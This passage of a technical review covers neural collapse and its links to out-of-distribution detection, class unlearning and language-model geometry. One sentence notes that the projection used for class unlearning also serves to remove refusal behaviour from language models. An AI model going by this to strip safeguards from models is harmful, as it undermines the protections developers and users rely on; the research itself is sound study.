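where N is the number of images in the current training batch. A feature whose nearest neighbour is 0.1 away contributes 2.3 to the sum, and one whose nearest neighbour is 0.01 away contributes 4.6. The penalty grows without limit as features merge, so the encoder has to keep them apart. Harun and colleagues also replaced the encoder's batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over many images, with a method that handles each image separately.

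The upper part, called the projector, supplies features for classification and detection. The weights of its two layers are fixed simplex frames, and it rescales its output to unit length. This design encourages collapse in the projector, while the penalty counteracts it in the encoder. The table compares the two parts in three networks, including ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

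| Network | Part | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In all three networks, the more collapsed part was better at detection and worse at transfer. Compared with ordinary versions of the same networks, the two-part design lowered detection error by 7 to 30 percentage points and ImageNet-100 accuracy by less than one point. The best projector still accepted 65% of foreign images. Transfer error fell by 7.7 points for VGG17 and 1.7 for ResNet18, but hardly changed for ViT-Tiny.

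Comparisons between designs give less support to the idea that NC1 controls the trade-off. The ordinary ViT-Tiny, with an NC1 of 2.47, was more collapsed than the projector, but its detection error was seven points worse, at 90.2%. Its transfer error was 52.7%, almost the same as the much less collapsed encoder's. The ordinary VGG17, with an NC1 of 0.77, was worse at detecting foreign images than the two-part network's encoder, which was less collapsed, with an NC1 of 2.18. The number of fixed layers mattered more than NC1. Going from one layer to two in the VGG17 projector barely changed NC1 (0.375 to 0.393) but reduced detection error from 87.4% to 65.1%.

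The transfer gain for VGG17 seems to come largely from the change of normalisation. When Harun and colleagues kept batch normalisation in the encoder, the transfer error was 52.0%, higher than the ordinary network's 49.5%. Without batch normalisation, it was 41.9%. The encoder was also less collapsed without batch normalisation, but the researchers also made the change because averages from the training data may not suit unfamiliar images. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

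### Feature length and normalisation

In VGG17, rescaling the projector's output to unit length (L2 normalisation) lowered NC1 from 0.58 to 0.39 and the detection error from 68.9% to 65.1%. Harun and colleagues attribute the improvement to stronger collapse. Their work builds on *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022), which connected normalisation with both earlier collapse and better detection.

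In a later paper, however, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that normalisation helps because it lets the lengths of the features vary. In ordinary training, a feature's length affects the loss, and collapse gives every class mean the same length. If the network divides each feature by its length before computing the class scores, the original length no longer affects those scores, so the directions can collapse while the lengths continue to vary. They argue that the features therefore keep more information, and they report competitive detection after only 60 passes through the training data for ResNet18 and 100 for ResNet50.

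Normalisation may therefore help detection by tightening the directions of the features, by letting their lengths vary, or both. Liu and Qin's detector uses both direction and length, and it also did better on networks trained with T2FNorm, which normalises features during training. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC rose from 88.8% to 92.7% for similar foreign datasets and from 91.3% to 97.6% for more distant ones. Testing detectors that use only direction or only length, on networks trained with and without normalisation, would show which change matters more.

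### Classifiers trained on a single domain

The usual benchmarks use varied photographs for training, but many practical classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite pictures. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that such classifiers discard the information that would show that an input is a different kind of image. A classifier of colon tissue has to tell tissue types apart, but it doesn't need to recognise that an image is a microscope slide, because every training image is one.

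Their theorem divides an input x into features that determine its class and independent features that identify its domain. It assumes that training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where z is the network's representation, y is the label and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises keeping information about the input, and the second rewards information about the label. Suppose z contains one bit that determines the class and two bits about the domain features. The total is 3 − β. Dropping the two domain bits lowers it to 1 − β without making the label any harder to predict. Any representation that minimises the total and still predicts the label as well as the full input does must therefore contain no information about the domain features.

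The theorem applies less directly to real networks. Cross-entropy does not explicitly penalise information about the input, although training often compresses that information to some degree. A property that never varies in the training data also carries zero information there, whatever the network does with it. If every training image is pink, the loss does not depend on how the network responds to green. The network might ignore green or react to it strongly, and a strong reaction could make a green image easy to detect as unfamiliar.

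The experiments covered 11 single-domain datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food and playing cards. Yang and colleagues held out a third of the classes in each dataset and trained on the rest. They then tested detectors on the held-out classes and on images from eight unrelated datasets. The table gives average detection errors for a ResNet50 that they fine-tuned on each dataset. The averages exclude an unusual collection of rocks.

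| Detector | New class, same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted probability | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Liu and Qin | 74.5% | 36.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbour in frozen DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% |

With the highest predicted probability as the detector, a classifier of colon tissue, for example, accepted 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of photographs of textures. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature is from a class mean relative to the usual scatter in each direction, had less than half the error on the same networks. The features must therefore have kept some information about the domain that the simpler detector failed to use. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not measure this information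 directly, and a detector can fail even when the information is present.

Their remedy, like Harun and colleagues' design, uses different features for different tasks. A filter based on DINOv2, a large image model trained on varied images without labels, first checks whether an input resembles the training domain. Its threshold is set to accept 99% of training images, and it rejects anything farther away. A detector that uses the classifier's own features then checks the remaining inputs for unknown classes. With nearest-neighbour detection, this cut the error on other domains from 25.8% to 2.5% and left the error on new classes almost unchanged. The filter worked poorly on the rocks, where it accepted 52.5% of images from other domains because outliers in the training data, such as a marble countertop, had made the threshold too loose.

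Domain feature collapse differs from neural collapse, and Yang and colleagues did not measure NC1 to NC4. A network with collapsed training features could still map foreign images away from the class means, and a network could discard domain information while keeping considerable scatter within each class. The two would coincide only if the network mapped all inputs, including foreign ones, to the class means.

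### Choosing a detector from the geometry

Liu and Qin's detector did much better than the highest predicted probability on ImageNet, but in these experiments it was only slightly better on foreign domains and was worse on new classes from the same domain. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) studied how such rankings change by comparing 22 detectors on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned vision transformers, using four image datasets and several training methods. They grouped the foreign datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's features.

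Detectors based on the size of the class scores did best on near datasets for the VGG-13 networks. Those based on class means, decision boundaries or neighbouring features became more competitive on more distant datasets. For the transformers, the leading detectors measured how much of a feature lay outside the main directions of the training features, or how badly those directions reconstructed it. The training method also changed the ranking. For example, one loss function made Mahalanobis distance competitive on far datasets, where other detectors otherwise led. The VGG-13 networks were much closer to collapse, with average NC3 values of 0.03 to 0.13, against 0.85 to 1.27 for the transformers. But the transformers also differed in architecture and pretraining, so collapse may not explain the difference in rankings.

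Networks with similar collapse metrics tended to have similar detector rankings. The correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across the training setups, and a weaker association remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy on familiar images. They then trained a model to recommend detectors from the collapse metrics of VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks. They measured regret, the gap in performance between the best detector on the recommended list and the best of all 22. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the recommendations reduced average regret by 55% on near datasets, 75% on middle ones and 80% on far ones.

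This comparison favours the recommendations because each list contained about eight detectors and only the best one counted. The reduction was about 36% on near and middle datasets and 65% on far ones when measured against random lists of the same size, which are a fairer baseline. The advantage disappeared outside closely related networks, with random lists doing about as well for fine-tuned vision transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models.

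## How easily can a class be removed from a collapsed classifier?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained network behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. Laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, and retraining a network from scratch after every request takes a lot of computation. Class unlearning removes a whole class, such as all the photographs of trucks. Researchers check that accuracy falls to zero on the forgotten class and stays the same on the others, and they usually compare the result with a network retrained without the class. The same kind of edit could also delete a class that a developer wants to keep.

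Reducing a class's accuracy to zero is very easy. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives a short proof for an edit that sets the class's final weights to zero and its offset to a huge negative number, so that the class never has the highest score. Images from the retained classes that the network classified correctly stay correct, because removing a losing score cannot change the winner. Some that it had mistaken for the forgotten class become correct. The features do not change, so every linear probe works as well as before.

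This proof applies to any network that picks the class with the highest score, so a small edit can remove a class whether or not the network has collapsed. Collapse matters for an edit that goes further and removes the class's direction from the features themselves.

### Flattening the simplex

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, proved that this edit leaves the other classes in a simplex frame. Let v₁, …, v_K be the unit vectors of a simplex frame, so that any two have inner product c = −1/(K − 1), and let u be the class to forget. The edit, which researchers also use to remove refusal from language models, is a projection that subtracts from each feature z its component along v_u:

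Pz = z − (v_u·z) v_u

This sends v_u to zero and every other vᵢ to vᵢ − c v_u. The new vectors all have the same squared length, and every pair has the same inner product:

squared length = 1 − 2c² + c² = 1 − c²

inner product = c − 2c² + c² = c − c²

Dividing the second by the first gives the new cosine:

(c − c²)/(1 − c²) = c/(1 + c) = −1/(K − 2)

This is the cosine of a simplex frame with K − 1 vectors. The new vectors have equal lengths, so they form such a frame.

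With four classes, c is −1/3. The projection shortens the three retained vectors from 1 to √(8/9), about 0.94, and changes the cosine between them from −1/3 to −1/2. The four class vectors form a tetrahedron. If the forgotten corner points straight up, the projection flattens the tetrahedron onto a horizontal plane, where the three lower corners form an equilateral triangle and the top corner lands at its centre.

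The retained vectors are shorter, but any two remain 1.63 apart, because they all have the same component along v_u and removing it shifts them all equally. If the final weights also form a simplex frame, the projection changes every retained class's score by the same amount for any feature, so decisions between retained classes don't change. The forgotten class's score becomes zero. The weights of a simplex frame sum to zero, so the retained scores now also sum to zero and at least one of them is zero or higher. Assuming equal offsets, the forgotten class can therefore never have the single highest score. In the ideal case, then, the projected network makes the same predictions as one with the class's output deleted.

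Le and colleagues also prove what they call complete forgetting. As the scatter within classes shrinks to zero, the projected features of the forgotten class shrink to the origin, and the network gives every retained class the same probability. But a linear probe could still recover the forgotten class after a perfect projection, because the centre of the triangle is easy to tell apart from its corners. Suppose a new linear classifier scores each retained class by how far a feature extends towards its corner, and always gives the forgotten class a score of 0.5. A retained feature scores 0.94 for its own class, and a forgotten feature scores 0 for every retained class, so the classifier labels both correctly.

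### How well the projection works in practice

The table gives Le and colleagues' results for the pure projection, without any further training. PathMNIST contains microscope images of tissue.

| Network and dataset | Retained accuracy, before → after | Forgotten accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.47% → 94.97% | 95.03% → 0% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 77.69% → 77.65% | 92.00% → 0% |
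| Vision transformer, PathMNIST | 87.49% → 87.14% | 96.83% → 0% |

The retained classes lost at most 0.35 percentage points of accuracy, as we would expect from the theorem. The small gain on CIFAR-10 probably comes from images that the network used to misclassify as the forgotten class. Other methods that used only images of the forgotten class reduced retained accuracy more. The best of them on CIFAR-10 lowered it to 88.7%, and the network still recognised 2.4% of the forgotten images.

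The projection removed classes less cleanly outside ordinary classifiers. CLIP has no final weights for each class, so the researchers removed the direction of the class's name in CLIP's text features. For five ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 42–100% to 6–22%, with little harm to other classes. They also tested a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Its overlap with the true outlines of the removed category fell to almost zero, but its average overlap for the remaining categories also fell, by 7.4 points when they removed cats and by 1.4 when they removed bicycles.

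Le and colleagues report that the average angle between their classifiers' weight vectors was almost exactly the simplex angle, as evidence that the classifiers had collapsed far enough. This is a weak test, because any K equal-length vectors that sum to zero have an average cosine of −1/(K − 1), even if some pairs are much closer than others.

The projection alone leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so anyone with the full network can undo it. To extend the forgetting to those layers, the researchers trained them to produce the projected features directly, using only images of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy to 0.4% on the forgotten class and 92.9% on the retained classes. They then compared the network's features with those of a network retrained without the forgotten class, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For images of that class, the similarity was 0.31, only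 slightly higher than the 0.26 measured before any unlearning.

Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, tested the pure projection with linear probes. On CIFAR-100, the projected network never predicted the forgotten class, but a new probe trained on its features correctly classified 75% of that class's images. This is not surprising, because a ResNet18 feature has 512 dimensions and the projection removes only one. On face recognition features, by contrast, the ordinary probe recovered almost nothing, although a classifier with a narrower task could still separate the forgotten person's features from those of the person the network now mistook them for.

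### Turning one weight vector away

Most unlearning methods do not use a projection. They continue training the network with a loss that discourages the correct answer on the forgotten class. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, asked what such training does to a collapsed classifier. They analysed NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forgotten class while lowering it on the others, under the assumptions that the features have collapsed to a simplex frame and do not move. Only the final weights can then change. Their Proposition 1 states that, with weight decay, the weights end up as

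w_u = −(1 − γ) v_u for the forgotten class

wᵢ ∝ α vᵢ + β v_u for each retained class

where α, β and γ are between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weight vector turns to point directly away from its class mean, and the others tilt slightly towards that mean. A forgotten image has the feature v_u, whose cosine with w_u is −1, the lowest possible value. Its cosine with every other weight vector is higher, so a network that picks the highest cosine never chooses the forgotten class.

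For example, suppose there are four classes, with α = 0.8, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, and the second formula holds as an equality. A forgotten image then scores −0.90 for its true class and −0.07 for each of the others. An image from a retained class scores 0.73 for its own class, 0.30 for the forgotten class and −0.33 for each of the remaining two. The network therefore classifies every retained image correctly and misclassifies every forgotten one, even though its features have not changed.

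Gao and colleagues call this feature-classifier misalignment. NC3 fails for the forgotten class but still holds approximately for the rest. In their CIFAR-10 measurements, the forgotten class's weight vector moved away from its class mean during unlearning, while the retained classes' weight vectors stayed aligned with theirs.

They then tested several unlearning methods on ResNet18 networks, removing each CIFAR-10 class in turn. Random-label training gives the forgotten images random wrong labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights with the largest gradients. NegGrad+ is a version of NegGrad. SCRUB trains a copy of the network so that its outputs differ from the original's on forgotten images and match them on the rest. UNSIR trains on noise designed to damage the forgotten class, then repairs the network with retained images. The table gives average accuracy on test images.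 The last two columns show results when the network's features are kept but its final layer is replaced, with a linear probe in the first and a nearest-class-mean classifier in the second.

| Network | Retained, output | Forgotten, output | Forgotten, linear probe | Forgotten, nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Random label | 92.9% | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
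| SalUn | 93.2% | 0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| UNSIR | 91.8% | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB | 91.4% | 0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
| NegGrad+ | 92.9% | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 94.7% | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |

After random-label training, the network had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class, but a linear probe was nearly as accurate as before. Updating only the final layer worked just as well, with 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the retained ones, and left the features unchanged. Most methods gave similar results on CIFAR-100, although removing several classes at once was sometimes less complete.

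Training can also suppress a class by changing layers before the final one. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, found that about 92% of the squared gradient for forgetting a CIFAR-10 class falls in a ResNet18's last layers. When they froze those layers and trained only the earlier ones, the network still forgot the class at its output, but a linear classifier could still separate it. Misalignment is therefore a common way for training to reach zero accuracy, but forcing training to get there another way did not erase the class.

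### How much would any network reveal?

A linear probe recognised 77% of the forgotten class's examples from the features of a network that had never trained on that class. Features that distinguish cars from ships also help to recognise trucks, and much of what a probe recovers is this kind of transfer from the other classes. The right baseline for the random-label result of 92.5% is therefore 77% rather than zero. NegGrad+ and SCRUB left the class less recoverable than retraining did.

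This baseline varies a lot. On CIFAR-100, Gao and colleagues' probe recognised 85% of the forgotten class in the retrained network, 79% after random-label training and 75% in the original network, so the probe gave no sign that random-label training had left extra information behind. They removed only five classes from CIFAR-100, and the results differed widely between classes. For vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet, the baseline on CIFAR-10 was 97.7%, almost the same as the original network's 98.2%. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which also used a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, reports a baseline of 45%, compared with 75% for an unlearning method whose output accuracy was zero.

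Cai and colleagues also tested a network with random weights. On CIFAR-100, a probe recognised 4.6% of forgotten images from the random network's features and 75.5% from those of a retrained network. Nearly all of the probe's ability to recognise the forgotten class therefore comes from training on the other classes. Across their datasets and networks, the forgotten class was also easier to recognise after retraining when the original network was more accurate.

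Changing one weight vector and one offset can therefore be enough to remove a category's output, but the network's representation of that category can persist, in some cases much more strongly than in a retrained network.

Whether persistence matters depends on the purpose of removal. If the aim is to undo the influence of certain photographs, it is enough that the network reveals no more than one retrained without them. But even retraining does not prevent someone from recognising a person from the features. Persistence also makes removal easier to reverse. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports ten cases in which random-label training had reduced a class's accuracy to 1% or less. The paper's relearning method restored it to 89–100%, while accuracy on the retained classes fell from about 87% to 79–85%.

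### Tying the weights to the class means

If unlearning succeeds by turning a weight vector away from its class mean, one remedy is to keep the vector from turning. Gao and colleagues replace the final layer with a class-mean classifier. At the start of each pass through the data, they compute the average feature of every class, subtract the overall mean, scale the results to unit length and use them as the final weights. They keep these weights fixed while an ordinary unlearning method updates the earlier layers, then compute the means again. Unlearning can then lower accuracy on the forgotten class only by moving features.

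The table gives the results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class.

| Method with class-mean weights | Retained, output | Forgotten, output | Forgotten, linear probe | Same probe without class-mean weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 94.3% | 80.7% | 85.7% | 92.5% |
| SalUn | 94.3% | 78.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 91.9% | 54.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% |
| SCRUB | 92.5% | 33.8% | 60.7% | 74.8% |
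| UNSIR | 91.8% | 12.9% | 31.2% | 85.3% |

UNSIR improved most. Its probe accuracy fell to 31%, far below the retrained network's 77%, and its accuracy on the retained classes was about two points below the original network's. Random-label training and SalUn barely removed the class, and their probe accuracy stayed above the retrained baseline. Gao and colleagues write that their method consistently beats this baseline, but only the UNSIR version did so in all six combinations of dataset and number of forgotten classes.

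The main drawback is that none of the methods reached zero output accuracy any longer. A developer could fix this by deleting the class's output afterwards, without harming the retained classes. The method also needs the retained training data, and it adds a pass through all the data each time it recomputes the means. The damage was greater on vision transformers, where probe accuracy on the retained classes fell from 90% to about 84% for one forgotten CIFAR-100 class.

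Cai and colleagues designed their method, ERASE, for services that give out features but keep the network private. It moves each feature of the forgotten class to where the features of a randomly chosen retained class should lie, estimating those locations partly from NC3. It also reshapes the cluster to match, because a nonlinear classifier can detect clusters that have only been moved. On CIFAR-100, a linear probe then recognised none of the forgotten class, and accuracy on the retained classes was 78.6%. ERASE does not change the private network, so it hides the class only from people who receive the edited features.

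### When collapse is incomplete

Real networks have only an approximate simplex frame, so the projection can harm the retained classes. Let û be the unit vector along the forgotten class's weights. Removing û from a feature z lowers the score for class i by

(û·wᵢ)(û·z)

In an exact simplex frame, û·wᵢ is the same for every retained class, so all their scores change by the same amount. If one retained class resembles the forgotten one, its score falls while the others' scores may rise.

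Suppose trucks are removed from a ten-class network with unit weight vectors by projecting out the truck vector. The weight vectors for cars and trucks have a cosine of 0.3, and every other pair has the simplex value of −0.11. For a typical car image, whose feature vector equals the car weight vector, the "car" score falls from 1 to 0.91, and its lead over an unrelated class shrinks by about 11%. If the cosine between cars and trucks were 0.8, the lead would shrink by about two thirds. Moderate departures from the simplex therefore have little effect, but removing a class can substantially weaken the classification of closely related ones. In minority collapse, the extreme case, two rare classes share one weight vector, so projecting out one removes both. Deleting a class's output instead leaves the other classes' scores unchanged, whatever the angles between the weight vectors.

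If the forgotten class has not shrunk to a point, the projection does not move all its images to the origin. The network then spreads them among the retained classes according to their remaining differences, which a probe can also use.

*Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) tests how far a related method depends on collapse. The method adds a small transformation after the feature layer and trains it to make the features of forgotten images resemble those of an average image. When the retained data is unavailable, the final-layer weights substitute for the retained class means, which is justified if NC1 and NC3 hold. On CIFAR-10, the network's predictions matched those of the nearest-class-mean rule on 99.96% of training images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they matched on 93.6%, and the features were much more scattered.

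The researchers then added increasing amounts of random noise to the substitute means. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 93.2% to 71.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.6% to 44.2% on Tiny ImageNet, while accuracy on the forgotten class stayed below 7% throughout. In this test, a poor match to the collapsed geometry reduced accuracy on the retained classes but did not prevent forgetting. The noise affected only the method's estimate of the class means, not the network's features. Applying the same projection to networks trained to different degrees of collapse would more directly measure how a poor match affects retained accuracy.

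## Do language models undergo neural collapse?

A language model is also a classifier, but it isn't obvious that we should expect it to collapse. It learns to predict each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it, so its classes are the possible next tokens. Given "Mary broke the", it computes a feature h for this context, and its final layer gives every token c in the vocabulary a score w_c·h, usually without an offset. Every context that comes just before "window" in the training text is a training example of the class "window", and under full neural collapse all these contexts would have the same feature.

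### Four missing conditions

Neural collapse normally needs few classes, equal class sizes, one correct label per input and training that continues past zero error. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) point out that language modelling meets none of these conditions.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000, while their features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A simplex frame for 50,000 classes would need 49,999 dimensions. The nearest substitute is to spread the class means as evenly as possible over a sphere, which is called hyperspherical uniformity.

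The classes also differ greatly in size. Wu and Papyan used TinyStories, a collection of 2.1 million simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

The same context can have several valid continuations. More than half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows only three quarters of the time. The network computes the same feature every time, so this feature belongs to the comma's class and to at least one other. If both classes shrank to points, the two points would have to coincide. The loss also can't reach zero, because even the best possible prediction, which gives the comma a probability of 0.75, has an average loss of at least 0.56 at this position. This is why the collapse theorem of Súkeník and colleagues doesn't cover ordinary language pretraining.

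Finally, most language models pass through their training text only once or a few times, so they never come near the terminal phase of training.

### Models trained on children's stories

Wu and Papyan asked whether language models move towards collapse anyway. They trained 30 model designs on TinyStories, which contains 29,233 different tokens and gives about 470 million training examples. The models had 1 to 12 layers and features of 64 to 1,024 dimensions, and the largest had 205 million parameters. The researchers also varied the number of passes through the data (one, three or ten) and the strength of weight decay.

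To measure NC1, they compared every pair of tokens a and b using

(σₐ² + σ_b²) / (2‖μₐ − μ_b‖⁴)

where σₐ² is the average squared distance of token a's features from their mean μₐ. This quantity fell as the models became larger, especially wider, and as they trained for longer. It also closely followed the validation loss, which is the loss on stories that the model had not seen.

The other properties gave mixed results. As the models grew, the class means became more equal in length and spread more evenly over the sphere, but the cosines between them became more variable, which goes against NC2. NC3 failed because the weight vectors did not align with the class means, and larger models came no closer to alignment. For NC4, the network's prediction matched the nearest class mean far more often than chance, and more often in larger models.

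Larger models have both lower loss and lower NC1 values, so a correlation across sizes doesn't show that collapse itself helps. To remove the effect of size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model, changing only the order of the training data. NC1 explained 19% of the variation in validation loss between the copies, NC3 explained 32%, and NC4 and uniform spreading over the sphere each explained 49%. The NC1 result has a p-value of 0.0485, which is weak evidence given that they tested seven measurements. The other three results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Some aspects of the geometry therefore seem to be associated with better predictions, but the evidence is weaker for NC1, the shrinking of each class to a point.

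### A metric that depends on feature length

Wu and Papyan's NC1 metric is also flawed because it depends on the scale of the features. If every feature doubles in length, the numerator grows fourfold and the denominator sixteenfold, so the metric falls to a quarter of its value although the geometry is the same. The class means grew longer in wider models and with more training. If each coordinate stays a similar size as a model becomes wider, going from 64 to 1,024 dimensions multiplies squared distances by 16 and divides the metric by 16.

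*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that this kind of metric produced a false result in an earlier version of the paper. That version claimed that clustering improved 145-fold between the smallest and largest models in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The increase in width from 512 to 4,096 dimensions accounted for a factor of 64. With a metric that does not depend on length, larger models were no more collapsed, and if anything slightly less.

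### The average cosine proves nothing

The earlier version also grouped tokens into ten categories and found an average cosine of about −0.10 between the category means. This is close to the −0.111 of a simplex frame of ten vectors, but it is weak evidence for one because random groupings of the same tokens matched the simplex value as well or better. The average angle that Le and colleagues reported for their classifiers was weak evidence for the same reason, which Abrahao proves in one line.

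Let v₁, …, v_K be vectors of equal length r that sum to zero. The squared length of their sum is also zero, and expanding it gives

0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖² = K r² + Σ vⱼ·vₖ

where the last sum runs over all K(K − 1) ordered pairs with j ≠ k. Each term in it is r² times a cosine, so the cosines add up to −K and their average is −1/(K − 1).

Subtracting the overall mean from any set of vectors makes them sum to zero. If the centred vectors also have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine equals the simplex value, whatever their directions. For example, two vectors at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0) occupy only two points on a line, but their average cosine is −1/3, the same as for a regular tetrahedron, because two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of −1.

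The original tests of neural collapse in image classifiers do not have this flaw, because they measured how far each pair's cosine lies from −1/(K − 1). In the example, that distance averages 0.89, while a tetrahedron would give 0. Wu and Papyan also measured the variation between pairs, and that measure showed their larger models moving away from equal angles.

### Where the variance goes

Instead of using these metrics, Abrahao divides the total variance of a model's internal vectors into three parts: the scatter of contexts around the mean for their next token, the distance of each token's mean from its category's mean, and the distance of the category means from the overall mean. The parts add up to the total, so each can be expressed as a percentage that doesn't depend on the length of the vectors.

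Suppose features are single numbers, with nouns centred on 5 and verbs on −5. Each category has two equally common tokens, whose means lie 1 above and 1 below the centre, and contexts scatter around each token's mean with a standard deviation of 2. The variance is 4 within tokens, 1 between tokens of a category and 25 between categories, so differences between categories account for 83% of the total variance. Under full collapse, the variance within tokens would be zero.

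Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on Wikipedia text, using vectors from the second-to-last layer. The categories were ten clusters of token means. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Context, within a token | Token, within a category | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
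| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

Scatter within tokens made up 79–91% of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost along a single line. Differences between tokens of the same category contributed 4–13%, and differences between categories 4–12%. These shares did not consistently rise or fall with model size, even though the largest model had about 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. They also barely changed when Abrahao increased the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000.

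Some of the within-token scatter comes from how the classes are defined. A context with several valid continuations belongs to the class of whichever token came next, so the contexts in a class can differ widely even if the model predicts perfectly.

The categories don't form a regular simplex either. Weight decay penalises every token's weight vector, so if 100 tokens share a component of length a, the penalty for that component is 100a². The total penalty is therefore lower when larger categories have shorter shared components. With two categories, the best lengths are inversely proportional to the number of different tokens in each. Abrahao tested 24 combinations across four trained models, and categories with more tokens had shorter average weight vectors in all of them, although the effect was much weaker than this formula predicts.

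### An information floor

Abrahao argues that the variance within categories is information that the model needs, and that more training would not remove it. The proof concerns a category with two tokens, such as "he" and "she". Given that the next token is one of these, the model gives "he" the probability

q = 1/(1 + e^(−u·h))

where u is the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. (A constant added to u·h would make no difference to the argument.) If q changes with the context, h must change too. The theorem gives the minimum amount:

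D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

D is the average squared distance of the category's features from their mean, q̄ is the average of q, and R is an upper limit on the length of u. I is the information that the context provides about the choice, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄.

The proof has three steps. For two outcomes, the divergence is at most (q − q̄)²/(q̄(1 − q̄)), so the variance of q is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I. The sigmoid that turns u·h into a probability has a slope of at most 1/4, so the variance of u·h is at least 16 times the variance of q. Since u has length at most R, the variance of u·h is at most R²D.

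Suppose q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5 and I is 0.37, so with R = 1 the variance of the features must be at least 1.47. The true minimum is 4.8, so the bound is loose. If q were the same in every context, I would be zero and the features could collapse to a point. For categories of more than two tokens, the bound is a conjecture, and Abrahao expects it to be far weaker for large categories.

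The floor rules out less than the paper's title implies, because it applies to categories and not to single tokens. If every context determined the choice between "he" and "she", all the "he" features could lie at one point and all the "she" features at another, and D would still be large enough. Uncertainty prevents the features for a single token from collapsing. "He" can follow a context that gives it a probability of 0.6 or one that gives it 0.9, and those two contexts need different features.

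Abrahao then tested whether categories that need more information from the context are also more spread out. Across 157 categories in four models, the spread of token means within a category correlated with the information I at 0.755, after controlling for how common the category is, how many tokens it has and how unpredictable those tokens are without context. The correlation was positive for all 16 combinations of model and grouping.

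Both quantities came from the same model, which could create a correlation on its own. But the correlation was still 0.68 when Abrahao estimated the information from word counts, and one model's information also predicted the spread in a different model, with a median correlation of 0.76. The relationship is therefore unlikely to be a mere artefact. The total variance within categories showed no consistent relationship with the information, so the result explains only the 4–13% of that variance that separates tokens. Abrahao attributes the much larger scatter within each token to storing context for the rest of the model's predictions.

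### Categories form, fade and partly return

In image classifiers, classes keep tightening late in training, but Abrahao found a different pattern when he tracked the category share through saved copies of six Pythia models. The share started at about 3%, jumped between training steps 32 and 64, and peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps. It then fell to around 6% as the scatter within tokens grew again. In four of the six models it later rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, as in Pythia-160M, where it went from 6.5% at step 4,000 to 11.4% at step 143,000. It rose only slightly in Pythia-6.9B and kept falling in Pythia-1B, and Abrahao does not know why. The models' predictions improved throughout.

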